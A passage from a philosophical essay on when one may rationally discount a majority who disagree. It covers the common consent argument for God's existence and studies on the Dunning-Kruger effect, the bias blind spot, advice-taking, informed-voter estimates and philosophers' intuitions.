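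Awkwardly, the man in the foil hat can also use the lenient rule to discount the majority. The more of other people's beliefs he rejects, the fewer neutral reasons he has to consider them his equals, and the less their disagreement needs to trouble him. He would have to ignore much evidence of their competence, since he can see that they find their way home, repair their cars and predict eclipses. But someone who rejects only the majority's moral or political outlook can discount it more easily, and the lenient rule may allow this whether or not they are right.

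### "I can't show that they are my equals"

Some people might hope to escape the problem by pointing out that they rarely know of any peers. King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, argues that such knowledge is rare. He defines peers strictly, as people who have the same evidence and are equally good at responding to it. To know that they are in a dispute with a peer, people need good reason to think that both conditions hold and that the two sides are not just using a word in different ways.

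King describes two philosophers who specialise in the same question, trained at similar schools and have often discussed their reasons. Even they have not read all the same arguments. He then imagines a pair who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of their thinking time. These two might share all their arguments, but they may still have different intuitions, and hardly anyone takes such trouble. Equal ability is just as hard to confirm, because it can depend on logical skill, care, eyesight and background beliefs, and track records are often unavailable.

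One could relax the definition to allow small differences, but King points out that a small difference can be decisive. If two detectives share all their evidence except the one clue that proves the suspect's guilt, the detective who has it need not defer to the other.

King still thinks that when people can't tell whether their evidence or judgment is better than a dissenter's, this uncertainty may itself be a reason for doubt. He finds it plausible that people can't rationally hold a belief if they know that someone disagrees and have no reason to think themselves better placed to be right. This is close to the strict rule that Christensen rejects. King leaves open how often people are in that position and what sort of reason would be good enough.

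Being unable to show that people are your peers does not justify dismissing them, because people who are not peers may be better judges, and even worse judges can provide evidence. Suppose Ana has an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and she thinks her neighbour is equally likely to be as good a judge as she is or to be merely guessing. His chance of being right is then 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. If he disagrees with her, her confidence should fall from 80% to 68%. If nine such neighbours independently disagree with her, it should fall below 2%, even though she can't show that any of them is a peer.

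The lenient rule would reduce the pressure on Ana only if she had little neutral information about her neighbours, but she has plenty. They can see the ceiling, they notice the weather, and they agree with her about nearly everything except this leak. To discount their opinions, she needs evidence about how people like them judge leaks like this one.

### A majority that Ana can discount

Suppose the company that manages Ana's building also manages many others of the same design, with a heating pipe above the top-floor corridor. It has a file on 40 earlier damp patches. Workers opened the ceiling each time and found a leaking roof in 20 cases and a leaking pipe in the other 20. The file records that a majority of residents had blamed the roof beforehand in 19 of the 20 roof cases, but also in 17 of the 20 pipe cases, because both kinds of patch spread in wet weather.

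A majority therefore blames the roof only slightly more often when the roof is leaking (95%) than when a pipe is (85%). Its verdict multiplies the odds on the roof by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. Apprentices from the firm that trained Ana also examined the patches and were right in 16 of the 20 cases of each kind, which supports her starting credence of 0.8. If her mistakes are unrelated to the residents', her neighbours' opinion should lower that credence only to 0.78. Without the file, nine independent neighbours with a competence of 0.55 would have lowered it to 0.40.

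Ana can use the file without assuming that the pipe is leaking this time. She could have read it before the patch appeared, and her neighbours can read it too. They can't reply that they have lived in the building for years if the residents in the file had also lived in theirs for years. She also doesn't have to guess how much the nine influenced one another, because the file records how often whole majorities were right, and that rate already reflects any copying among their members.

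Twenty cases of each kind is a small sample, so the residents' true rate of blaming the roof for a leaking pipe might be 65%, not 85%. Ana's credence in the pipe should then fall to 0.73, but the pipe would still be much more likely than the roof. The file could also have counted against her. If the residents had blamed the roof in only 3 of the 20 pipe cases, their verdict would have raised the odds of a roof leak more than sixfold, and her credence in the pipe should have fallen to 0.39.

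Even with the file as it is, Ana should not decide in advance to ignore her neighbours. Most residents blamed a pipe in 3 of the 20 pipe cases but in only 1 of the 20 roof cases, assuming they always blamed either a pipe or the roof. If most of her neighbours had blamed the pipe, that would have tripled the odds that it was the cause and raised her credence from 0.8 to about 0.92.

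## A worked dispute: widespread belief in God

Ana has a fair reason to discount her neighbours because workers opened 40 ceilings and found out who had been right. Nobody has a comparable record for beliefs about God. Most people believe in God, and since antiquity some philosophers have treated this as evidence that God exists. This is called the *common consent argument*, or *consensus gentium* ("agreement of the peoples"). Both its critics and its defenders have tried to discount the people who disagree with them.

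### From "everyone believes it" to a modest claim

The crudest version of the argument is that everyone believes God exists, so God exists. Kelly points out that the premise is obviously false and that the conclusion would not follow anyway. More careful versions go back at least to Plato's *Laws*, in which a character cites as evidence that both Greeks and barbarians believe in gods. Hunt (2022), in *Common Consent Arguments for Belief in God*, describes a version from the Roman philosopher Cicero, one of whose characters argues that the belief is too constant and universal to be explained by education and custom, so it must be innate.

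Defenders have disagreed about how much the argument proves. According to Paul Edwards's survey *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*, the nineteenth-century theologian Robert Flint thought it showed only that more direct evidence existed, while Father Bernard Boedder thought it had "absolute value in itself". Philosophers later lost interest. Kelly suggests that this was partly because non-believers grew in number in Western Europe, and partly because the argument had become tied to the doctrine of innate ideas, which Locke and others attacked.

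Kelly thinks the argument needs neither universal belief nor innate ideas. He suspects that a belief acquired from experience would be better evidence than an innate one, because evolution could have produced the innate belief for reasons unrelated to its truth. His version starts from the claim that a "strong supermajority" of the world's population believes in God. The sociologist Phil Zuckerman, an atheist, put the share at about 88%. Kelly asks whether this is significant evidence that God exists. An atheist could agree that it is but think that the existence of evil is stronger evidence against God's existence.

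The size of the majority depends on what counts as belief in God. Hunt estimates that about 57% of people belong to religions that worship the God of Abraham and about 80% believe in God in some broader sense. Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, arrives at about 90% by asking only about a "High God", a supreme being who created or governs everything. Defining God more vaguely increases the number of believers, but their agreement then supports only the vaguer claim.

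Kelly treats the step from belief to truth as an *inference to the best explanation*. A group's agreement supports an opinion only if the best explanation of the agreement includes the truth of that opinion. Matheson, in *The Common Consent Argument*, applies this to Kelly's example of neighbours who all expect the recycling truck. The simplest explanation is that the truck is coming, though the neighbours might all have mistaken the day, received false notices from a prankster, or talked themselves into expecting the truck because their bins are so full. To resist the argument about God, a critic has to show that something else explains the widespread belief about as well.

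### Are believers less informed?

Kelly first considers the reply that non-believers are on average better informed or more sophisticated. If so, giving their opinions the proper extra weight might favour atheism. Kelly takes no position on which side is better informed, but answers that many less-informed opinions can still outweigh a few better-informed ones, as in the urn example.

At 88%, believers outnumber everyone else by more than seven to one. If all opinions were independent and a typical believer had a competence of 0.55, a typical non-believer would need a competence above 0.81 for the two sides to carry equal weight. If the believer's competence were 0.6, the non-believer would need more than 0.95. A moderate advantage in education would therefore not be enough, although assuming independence strongly favors the believers.

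Braddock questions whether non-believers have any advantage. Most philosophers are atheists, but he cites surveys in which more than 70% of philosophers of religion believe in God. In another survey, more than half of the members of a large American scientific society believed in God or a higher power. These figures do not settle who the experts are, since an atheist can cite the majority of philosophers and a theist can cite the majority of specialists. People who already believe may also be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, in which case the 70% partly reflects who chose the subject rather than what they learned from studying it.

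The two sides may also disagree about what counts as expertise. Braddock argues that if the evidence for God includes religious experience and simple reflection on why the world exists, educated non-believers are no better placed to judge it than his grandfather. If the evidence consists mainly of technical arguments, training matters more. But the two sides also dispute whether religious experience is evidence at all, so neither can rely on its own answer to judge the other's expertise.

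Matheson raises the possibility that people are worse than chance on this question, so that widespread belief would count *against* God's existence. He notes that we can't test this directly, since believers are reliable about God if God exists and unreliable otherwise. He suggests looking at related questions instead, and finds that religious people disagree about nearly all of them. Warman and De Brasi reply in *Religious Belief and the Wisdom of Crowds* that physicists can disagree about how particles interact and still be right that particles exist.

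Their reply is correct but limited. Christianity, the largest religion, includes about 31% of the world's population, so most people must be wrong about which religion, if any, is true. But that question has many possible answers, and people who usually get it wrong could still do better than chance on the yes-or-no question of whether there is a God.

### Did believers make up their own minds?

Kelly thinks the best objection is that religious people did not form their beliefs independently. Most of them learned their religion from parents, teachers or missionaries. Nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. Even defenders of the argument must accept part of this objection. If billions of people had each judged independently, with only a 0.51 chance of being right, a majority this large would make God's existence practically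 certain, and hardly any modern defender claims that.

One reply, which earlier defenders emphasised, is that isolated peoples reportedly had something recognisable as religious belief, which they could not have copied from Europe. Kelly thinks this is a good defence, though he notes that anthropologists and others argued heatedly about whether those peoples believed in God or visitors had read the belief into what they heard.

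Even if the reports were accurate, they would reduce the count from billions of opinions to one for each separate tradition. Warman and De Brasi imagine hundreds of thousands of sects, each blindly following its own leader. If those leaders judged independently, there would still be hundreds of thousands of opinions to count. The real world has fewer independent opinions, because more than half of all people are Christians or Muslims, and those two religions share a common origin.

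Kelly's other reply is that religious belief persists. Children learn from adults that 2 + 2 = 4, but this does not explain why it keeps seeming true to them all their lives. Religious believers can also abandon what their parents taught them, but most do not. Kelly admits that this is much less impressive than the persistence of arithmetic. The persistence of religious belief is no evidence if believers never reconsider, like a schoolboy who copies an answer early in an exam and hands it in at the end.

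Braddock argues that believers do reconsider. He distinguishes blind copying from copying with some judgment, and cites a survey that asked about 1,000 Americans why they did or did not believe in God. The most common reason for belief, at 28.6%, was the design, beauty or complexity of the world. Another 20.6% cited their experience of God, and only 7.2% said they had been raised to believe. But people may not know why they believe something, and the 9.8% who cited the Bible were all relying on one source. Also, the persistence of a belief is evidence that it is true only if people would be more likely to give it up if it were false. Someone who adds up wrongly will soon be short of change, but it is less clear what would correct a mistaken believer or atheist.

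### Explaining belief without God

A critic can also offer a *debunking explanation*, which accounts for a belief without assuming it is true. Freud traced belief in God to people's wish for a better protector than their own fathers, and Marx to their need for consolation. Kelly finds Freud's theory implausible and agrees that such theories often lack independent evidence. But he points out that even an unconfirmed rival explanation can weaken an argument. Darwin's theory, for example, weakened the argument that living things must have a designer as soon as it became a plausible alternative.

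More recent explanations come from psychology and the study of evolution. Matheson describes the idea that humans have an overactive tendency to detect agents. Our ancestors lost little by mistaking the wind for a predator, but could die by mistaking a predator for the wind, so we may be inclined to see minds behind events that no mind caused. Braddock discusses the psychologist Ara Norenzayan's theory that belief in powerful, watchful gods helped large groups cooperate, and that these groups then outcompeted others.

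Like Ana's heating pipe, these theories explain why people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. They do not require believers to be ignorant or stupid.

Suppose the probability that belief would be this widespread is 0.9 if God exists and 0.05 if God does not exist. The ratio is 18, so learning how common belief is should raise a credence of 0.5 to about 0.95. If a good debunking explanation increases the second probability to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the credence should rise only to 0.6. These figures are invented, and most of the dispute is about what they should be. *The Consensus Gentium Argument* (Meierding 1998) uses Bayes' theorem, the rule behind this calculation, to defend the argument from widespread belief to God's existence.

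Some critics instead argue that the first probability is lower, because if God existed, belief would be nearly universal and we would not expect so many non-believers. Matheson compares this to hiring a gardener and coming home to find only 60% of the weeds gone. The result is disappointing, but a gardener's visit is still the best explanation if weeds rarely disappear by themselves. The logic is right, but we know far more about how weeds behave without a gardener than about what people would believe without a God.

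Braddock objects that debunkers must show that the mechanisms behind religious belief are unreliable, and that they can't do this without assuming that no God guided human evolution. But debunkers only need to argue that these mechanisms would probably have produced the belief even if there were no God. Braddock has a better answer to this argument, which is that cultural history could easily have gone differently, so it would be surprising for 90% of people to believe in God if there were none.

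This answer fits badly with his reply about independence, where he argued that human minds naturally incline towards belief in a High God. The stronger that inclination is, the less surprising widespread belief would be without a God. If widespread belief instead depended on accidents such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, most believers owe their belief to a few sources. Braddock could appeal to his further claim that God's existence would make such an inclination more likely to evolve, but that is a separate argument, and the number of believers adds little to it.

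### Gassendi's dismissal of atheists

Defenders of the argument have discounted their opponents too. Pierre Gassendi, a seventeenth-century French philosopher, accepted that atheists existed but called them "intellectual monstrosities" or "freaks of nature". Kelly notes that this suited the theory of innate ideas, which implies that an atheist must lack something every normal mind contains. Kelly considers the response unworthy of discussion, and Taggart (2024), in *The Birth Of Modern Atheism*, also denies that calling atheists unreasonable can save the argument.

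Gassendi's dismissal is circular if the only sign of an atheist's defect is atheism. It also resembles dismissing believers as unsophisticated, except that here the majority is dismissing a minority. Gassendi had been on the other side of such an argument. According to the encyclopedia article *Gassendi, Pierre (1592–1655)*, he cited disagreements among individuals to argue against Herbert of Cherbury, an English philosopher with his own theory of common consent.

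Gassendi did not need to help the argument, since a large majority can be good evidence even when many people dissent. Warman and De Brasi add that unanimity would be suspicious. If a ruler wins 100% of the vote, the election was most likely rigged, because even in a country of loyal supporters somebody would spoil a ballot. Similarly, if fallible people were judging mixed evidence about God, some would reach the wrong answer whether or not God exists.

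Some people on each side have gone further and denied that their opponents believe what they say. A few theists have claimed that atheists secretly believe in God and would show it in a crisis. Sceptics have replied that many professed believers do not act as if they believed. Hunt argues that someone who thought a lion was behind them would run, yet people who say that liars will burn go on lying. Kelly finds the sceptics' claim more plausible because it is about many believers, not all, but he still thinks that most people who profess belief in God do believe.

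### Trusting others as one trusts oneself

Zagzebski's defence starts from trust. In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (2013), she argues that nobody can lead a normal life without basic trust in their own faculties, and that consistency requires extending the same trust to other people. As Warman and De Brasi explain her version of the common consent argument, I can't prove my own mind is reliable without using it, so I have to presume that it is. Other people have the same kind of mind, so I should presume theirs are reliable too. If most of them believe in God, I have some reason to believe too, unless I find a specific reason to distrust them.

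On this view, people need no credentials or track record to be taken seriously, and anyone who wants to discount them must give a reason. Coady (2014) worries that Zagzebski relies too much on trust, particularly in religious authority, and recommends "selective mistrust". Dobrzeniecki (2018), in *Is the fact that other people believe in God a reason to believe?*, prefers her approach to Kelly's but argues that it has limits, since someone who does not trust their own reasoning about probabilities has no reason to presume that others reason well about probabilities. Following Thomas Aquinas, Dobrzeniecki doubts that people are entitled to trust their unaided judgment about God.

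That restriction is at least even-handed, because an atheist who discounts believers on this ground must also become less confident in atheism. Zagzebski's argument has a different gap, because even if we trust each person's mind, we still don't know how to count a thousand people who all trusted the same teacher. Kelly's worry about independence therefore applies again.

### Counting communities instead of heads

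The philosopher Tiddy Smith gives so much weight to independence that he concludes *animism*, the belief that some rocks, rivers, mountains and trees have spirits, is probably true. He argues that nearly every isolated community, in nearly every era, has come to this belief independently, while isolated communities agree much less about God. Theism has more followers today, but he discounts their numbers because conquest, disease, economic pressure and missionaries spread it. If he is right about the anthropology, Kelly's reply from isolated cultures supports nature spirits better than it supports God.

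Hendricks (2021), in *How to Debunk Animism*, answers that most people today do not believe in nature spirits, which is at least as strong evidence against them. If the spirits revealed themselves to people in the past, they should be revealing themselves to us. Smith replies that a conversion under threat is no evidence against the abandoned belief. This is a good reason to discount people who converted under threat, and it does not depend on whether spirits exist. However, it does not apply to people who gave up animism freely or never held it.

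Smith suggests that people who live in cities may lack the skill or sensitivity to notice spirits. This amounts to claiming that the majority is not competent to judge, and a theist could say the same of atheists who have never learned to pray. Without an independent way to check whether anyone has the skill, neither claim gives an outsider a reason to discount the majority.

Smith also wants to count children's opinions. He cites research in which young children attribute consciousness to objects that adults consider lifeless, and points out that about a quarter of the world's population is under 12. He asks whether growing up might destroy a reliable intuition rather than cure ignorance, as adults usually assume. Smith and Braddock both cite the psychologist Deborah Kelemen, who found that children explain natural objects by their purposes, such as rocks being pointy "so that animals wouldn't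 sit on them". Braddock takes her work as evidence that children naturally see the world as the product of a powerful designer, while Smith takes it as evidence that they see rocks as having minds. It is therefore unclear which view children's opinions support, even if they count.

Matheson notes that one can also turn the common consent argument on itself. Most people who have considered it think it is a bad argument, and one explanation is that they are right. Braddock's explanation is that philosophers inherited from the Enlightenment a habit of thinking for themselves and undervaluing other people's testimony. He may be right, but he is explaining away a majority of philosophers by their education, much as critics of the argument explain away a majority of believers.

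## What happens when ignorance is measured

Experiments can help answer whether philosophers' training makes them better judges and whether people can tell who is uninformed. Anyone who discounts a majority as uninformed claims to be able to tell. Ana has to recognise lack of skill in her neighbours, and be right about it more often than someone who is merely annoyed at being outnumbered.

### Unskilled and unaware

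Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who lack a skill often cannot tell that they lack it, because recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and see nothing wrong with the sentence. In four studies, Cornell students rated how funny jokes were (65 students), answered questions on grammar (84) or solved logic problems (45 and 140). They then guessed how they compared with other students. On average, those in the bottom quarter had done better than 12% of the others but thought they had done better than 62%.

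This pattern, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, would appear even if unskilled people understood themselves as well as everyone else does. If every student guessed that they had beaten 65% of the others, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 52 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. The real guesses were not far from this. Scientific American points out that in one of the logic studies, the lowest scorers guessed 62% and the highest 68%. Luck also exaggerates the pattern, because some people land in the bottom quarter after an unusually bad test, which makes their guesses look more inflated than usual.

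McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, separated these explanations. They gave 151 students and graduates, mostly from Edinburgh, puzzles in which one of two shapes completed a pattern. They ranked people's skill on 48 puzzles and compared scores with self-estimates on 90 others, so that luck on the same puzzles wouldn't affect both measures. The least skilled still overestimated themselves the most. But weaker performers were less confident than stronger ones when rating their confidence after each of the 90 puzzles. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though no worse than their limited grasp of the puzzles would predict. Their low scores explained the overestimation, and differences in self-insight, if anything, slightly reduced it.

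*Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) still finds an effect. It used records of 4,429 people born in Britain in one week of 1970, who had taken 18 tests by the age of 16 and answered seven questions about their own ability. Self-ratings followed ability more closely among the more able, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. Allowing for this difference raised the share of the variation in self-ratings that the tests explained from 25.0% to 27.6%.

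Even this small effect depends on how researchers convert self-ratings into numbers. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) criticises a study of 929 people that found no effect. Its researchers treated a self-rating of 20 out of 25 as a claim to an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Hiller thinks such a person more likely meant that they were cleverer than about 80% of people, an IQ of about 112. He recommends using percentiles. When Adamecz and colleagues used them as a check, the improvement fell from about 10% to 2%.

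One of Kruger and Dunning's results is harder to explain as a statistical artefact. The 140 students in the last study attempted ten problems of the following kind. Four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and one must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, but many people choose A and 7. The weakest 37 students solved an average of 0.3 problems, fewer than the 0.6 expected from tossing a coin for each card, yet they thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of all the students a ten-minute lesson in the correct method. Among the weakest, those who had the lesson lowered their estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

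The groups were small (19 and 18 students), and it is not surprising that people can mark their own work once they know the method. But the result suggests that people will be unaware of their ignorance when they follow a wrong method that seems right to them. These students were probably doing that, like the mathematicians who wrote to vos Savant, because they did worse than chance. People stuck on the Edinburgh puzzles may have had no such method, and could feel they were guessing.

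### Recognising skill in other people

Kruger and Dunning also tested the ability to judge other people's competence, which discounting requires. They invited the weakest 17 and the strongest 19 students from the grammar study back to mark five classmates' tests. The weak students' marks were off by about 3.5 questions on each 20-question test, and the strong students' by about 1.8. The correlation between the marks and the true scores was 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. If the marks and scores roughly follow bell curves, a weak student could pick the better of two tests about 62% of the time and a strong student about 73%, compared with 50% by guessing.

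So even the weakest students could recognise some skill, and even the strongest often misjudged it. Both groups could also read every answer they marked, whereas someone who discounts a majority usually knows only its conclusion. After the marking, the weak students did not lower their opinion of themselves, but the strong students raised theirs, because they had assumed that their classmates knew as much as they did. The strong students had the best reason to discount others' answers but had been discounting them too little.

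Self-confidence is no better a guide to skill. Adamecz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between people's estimates of their own ability and their measured ability was 0.33. At that correlation, the more confident of two people would be the more able one only about 61% of the time.

People who call the majority uninformed are often talking about politics, where the evidence conflicts. Hall and Smith (2025), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, studied undergraduates taking an introductory politics course over 11 semesters. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the 1,985 students averaged about 60% on a 42-question test and rated their own knowledge modestly on a scale from 0 to 10. About a third took the test before rating themselves, but this made no difference to their ratings.

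Hall and Smith conclude that people who know little about politics are aware of it, but part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They sorted students into fifths by score and by self-rating, and found that the average difference between the two was about zero. But if both measures divide the same students into five equal groups, the average difference has to be zero, even if every student is very overconfident. The students' modest self-ratings are better evidence, although nobody can say which rating from 0 to 10 matches a score of 60%. PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* reports the opposite result from research on how well people grasped particular facts. People may readily admit they know little about politics in general while feeling sure of the particular fact they are arguing about.

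Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated an earlier experiment with 756 American participants and confirmed that people rate themselves above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones. Ana is therefore most likely to think herself better than her neighbours when the question seems easy to her, but if it really is easy, they can probably answer it too.

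### The bias blind spot

People may be worse at judging bias than at judging skill. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described various biases to participants and asked how much each one affected them and other people. Participants rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Psychologists call this the *bias blind spot*, and a team led by Subramanya Chandrashekar replicated it in 2021. Ballantyne relies on such findings when he objects to people who conclude from introspection that they are unbiased.

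Richard West and colleagues found in 2012 that people who scored higher on measures of thinking ability had slightly larger bias blind spots. Perhaps they really were less biased and knew it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested this and two other explanations in experiments with 653 and 404 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in the first experiment rated their own bias at 4.20 on average and the average respondent's at 4.73. In the second experiment, the ratings were 4.36 and 4.84.

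In both experiments, people who scored higher on an intelligence test again had larger blind spots, although the correlation was only 0.20. The second experiment also measured six biases directly, for example by testing whether an irrelevant number affected people's estimates and whether they judged a decision by how it happened to turn out. More intelligent people showed less of three of these biases. But people with a larger blind spot for a bias, who considered themselves unusually free of it, showed less of it in only one case out of six, the tendency to think better of attractive people. Ana therefore can't treat her intelligence as evidence that she is the impartial one.

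The second explanation was that people judge themselves by looking inward and others by their behaviour. Pronin and Matthew Kugler had found this pattern in 2007. Mandel and colleagues found only a weak version, which accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's blind spots.

They favour a third explanation, that the experiments themselves produce much of the effect. Participants read that psychologists have shown that people have a certain bias, and then rate how biased the average person is. They can reasonably repeat what they have just read, but it tells them less about themselves. As this explanation predicts, 74% of participants in the first experiment put other people above the middle of the scale, but only 50% put themselves there. Participants' ratings of others also varied less than their ratings of themselves.

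This evidence is suggestive at best. More people rated others above the midpoint than rated themselves above it, but that is close to a restatement of the blind spot, and self-ratings could vary more simply because people differ. Better evidence comes from the 2002 study, in which participants rated their parents as about as unbiased as themselves. People may be less inclined to suspect bias in someone they know well than in "the average person". If so, they are especially likely to suspect it in a majority made up of strangers.

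None of these experiments asked participants about people who disagreed with them, and naïve realism gives people a further reason to suspect those who do. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* also mentions that people in a dispute tend to be too optimistic about how a neutral third party will rule.

### How much weight people give to advice

Experiments on advice measure how much people discount one another's judgments. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimate and let them revise their own. A person who first says 1850, sees an adviser's estimate of 1900 and changes their answer to 1865 has moved 15 of the 50 years, giving the advice a weight of 30% and their own estimate 70%. Participants used roughly these weights on average. Yaniv and Kleinberger call this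 *egocentric discounting* and suggest that it happens because people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

Some participants had good reason to trust themselves more than their advisers, but this can't be true of everyone, since the typical participant is no more accurate than the typical adviser when both come from the same group. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates halves the variance of the error. Giving the advice a weight of 30% reduces the variance to 58% of its original value, which is nearly as good.

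However, the average hides the more harmful habit of choosing one estimate outright when the two could be combined. In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that people often do this, and that most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Someone who ignores the adviser 40% of the time and averages the other 60% also gives advice an average weight of 30%, but their error variance falls only to 70% of what it would be without advice.

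Discounting reduces accuracy far more when there are many advisers. If Ana and nine equally accurate, independent people estimate a quantity, the average of all ten has 10% of the error variance of one person's estimate. If she gives her own estimate 70% of the weight and divides the rest among the nine, her error variance is 50%, five times as high. Albert Mannes (2009), in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, found that people give more weight to the opinion of a larger group, but not as much as they should. These experiments use questions with known answers, so they can show that people discount too much.

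### What would an informed public think?

A knowledgeable minority could still judge better than an ignorant majority. Researchers study how knowledge affects opinion by measuring the two separately and estimating what people would think if they knew more.

Suppose a survey asks 500 rich people and 500 poor people whether they support a policy and gives them a factual quiz. On the quiz, 400 of the rich but only 100 of the poor do well. Support for the policy is as follows.

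| Group | High quiz score | Low quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 70% of 400 people | 60% of 100 people |
| Poor | 45% of 100 people | 35% of 400 people |

Overall, 65% of the high scorers and 40% of the low scorers support the policy. Most of that gap exists because high scorers are usually rich. Among people with the same income, knowledge makes a difference of only 10 points. If everyone thought like the high scorers in their own income group, support would rise from 52.5% to 57.5%, not to 65%. Real studies make this adjustment for many characteristics at once.

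Larry Bartels (1996) applied this method to six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes*, using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each voter was. He estimated that the average voter's probability of supporting a given candidate was about ten points away from what it would have been with full information. Many of these errors cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did about five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better.

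If Bartels is right, lack of information pushes voters in a common direction, so a majority's size does not fully correct for that push. But he can't show that the informed vote would have been better. His estimate also assumes that uninformed people who learned more would think like informed people of the same age, income and so on. People who follow politics may differ from people who don't in ways that no survey records and that could affect both what they know and how they vote.

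### Economists against the public

Bryan Caplan uses the method more boldly in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). His main evidence is a 1996 survey by the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University, in which 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same questions. The two groups disagreed widely. For example, the public tended to call spending on foreign aid a major reason the economy was not doing better, while most economists said it was not a reason at all.

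Caplan considers two reasons to discount economists' views. They might be defending their own interests, since they are well paid and have secure jobs, or they might share an ideology. He therefore compares economists with members of the public who have the same income, job security, expected income growth, education, age, sex, race, party and political ideology. He attributes any remaining gap in beliefs to knowledge of economics, and uses it to estimate what the public would believe with the same training. By his calculation, self-interest and ideology together explain no more than a fifth of the overall gap between economists and the public. He concludes that the public is systematically mistaken, with too little trust in markets and too much suspicion of foreigners.

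The controls answer the crude objection that economists think as they do because they are rich or right-wing, but not the subtler one that they share other biases. Questions about party or ideology don't capture everything economists have in common, such as a habit of judging policies by their efficiency. People who already trust markets may also be more likely to study economics. Above all, a doctorate teaches facts, methods and assumptions together, and every economist in the survey has been taught all three. No comparison between economists and other people can therefore separate the effect of the facts and methods from the effect of the assumptions.

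The survey also did not test anyone's knowledge. Caplan infers economists' knowledge from their doctorates, and it is unclear how easily someone could earn one without accepting the disputed answers. He can reply that economists of the left and the right agree on many of these questions, and that more educated members of the public give answers closer to the economists'. These facts make a purely partisan explanation less likely, but shared training could still explain the economists' answers.

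His case is strongest where people can check the answer without trusting economists. Foreign aid makes up about 1% of American federal spending, so it can hardly be a major drag on the economy. Anyone can look this figure up, and it doesn't depend on economists' politics. The claim that free trade is good for a country is harder to check, and it depends partly on how one weighs cheaper goods against lost jobs.

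In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2013) found a similar gap between a panel of leading academic economists and a representative sample of Americans. The shares who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average, and personal characteristics and ideology explained only part of this. The gap was largest on the questions where economists agreed with one another most. This could be because the public is ignorant of well-established results, or because economists share assumptions that the public rejects.

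Sapienza and Zingales lean towards the second explanation. Nearly all the economists agreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars, but fewer than a quarter of the public did. The economists may assume that the government would return the money from the tax, while ordinary people may doubt it. The two groups would then be answering different questions, and the public's answer could be a reasonable judgment about politicians. Telling people what the economists thought had little effect. The economists agreed unanimously that share prices are hard to predict, but when people were told this, fewer of them agreed.

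This last result fits the advice experiments, since it is hard to believe that all those people had good grounds for ignoring a unanimous panel on how markets work. But it doesn't show whether the public was wrong about carbon taxes. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups about a tax whose revenue the government was certain to return.

### Philosophers and untrained intuitions

Philosophers often test a theory against their *intuitions*, or immediate judgments, about imaginary cases. Experimenters have found that ordinary people's intuitions can change with irrelevant details, such as the order in which they read the cases. Some philosophers reply that these findings don't threaten philosophy because trained philosophers judge the cases better. This reply, known as the *expertise defence*, amounts to discounting the majority as unskilled. Unlike most such claims, it makes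 a testable prediction.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people read moral cases affects philosophers' judgments less than other people's. They compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics. Some of the cases came from the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can save them by switching the vehicle to a track where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop the vehicle is to push someone in front of it. People who read about the pushing first tend to judge the switching more harshly. The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as the other groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the *doctrine of double effect*, the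 view that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect.

A second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), addresses the objection that philosophers don't publish their first reactions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

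In *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise*, Regina Rini (2015) objects to testing philosophers on famous cases. Philosophers have met the trolley problem many times, so they may be recalling past discussions while other people are judging it afresh. If so, the two groups are doing different tasks, and comparing them reveals little about their skill at judging a new case. This criticism of the comparison is fair, but it is awkward for anyone defending philosophers' expertise. If philosophers' opinions about their most familiar cases depend on the order of presentation, it is odd to expect their training to protect them better on unfamiliar ones.

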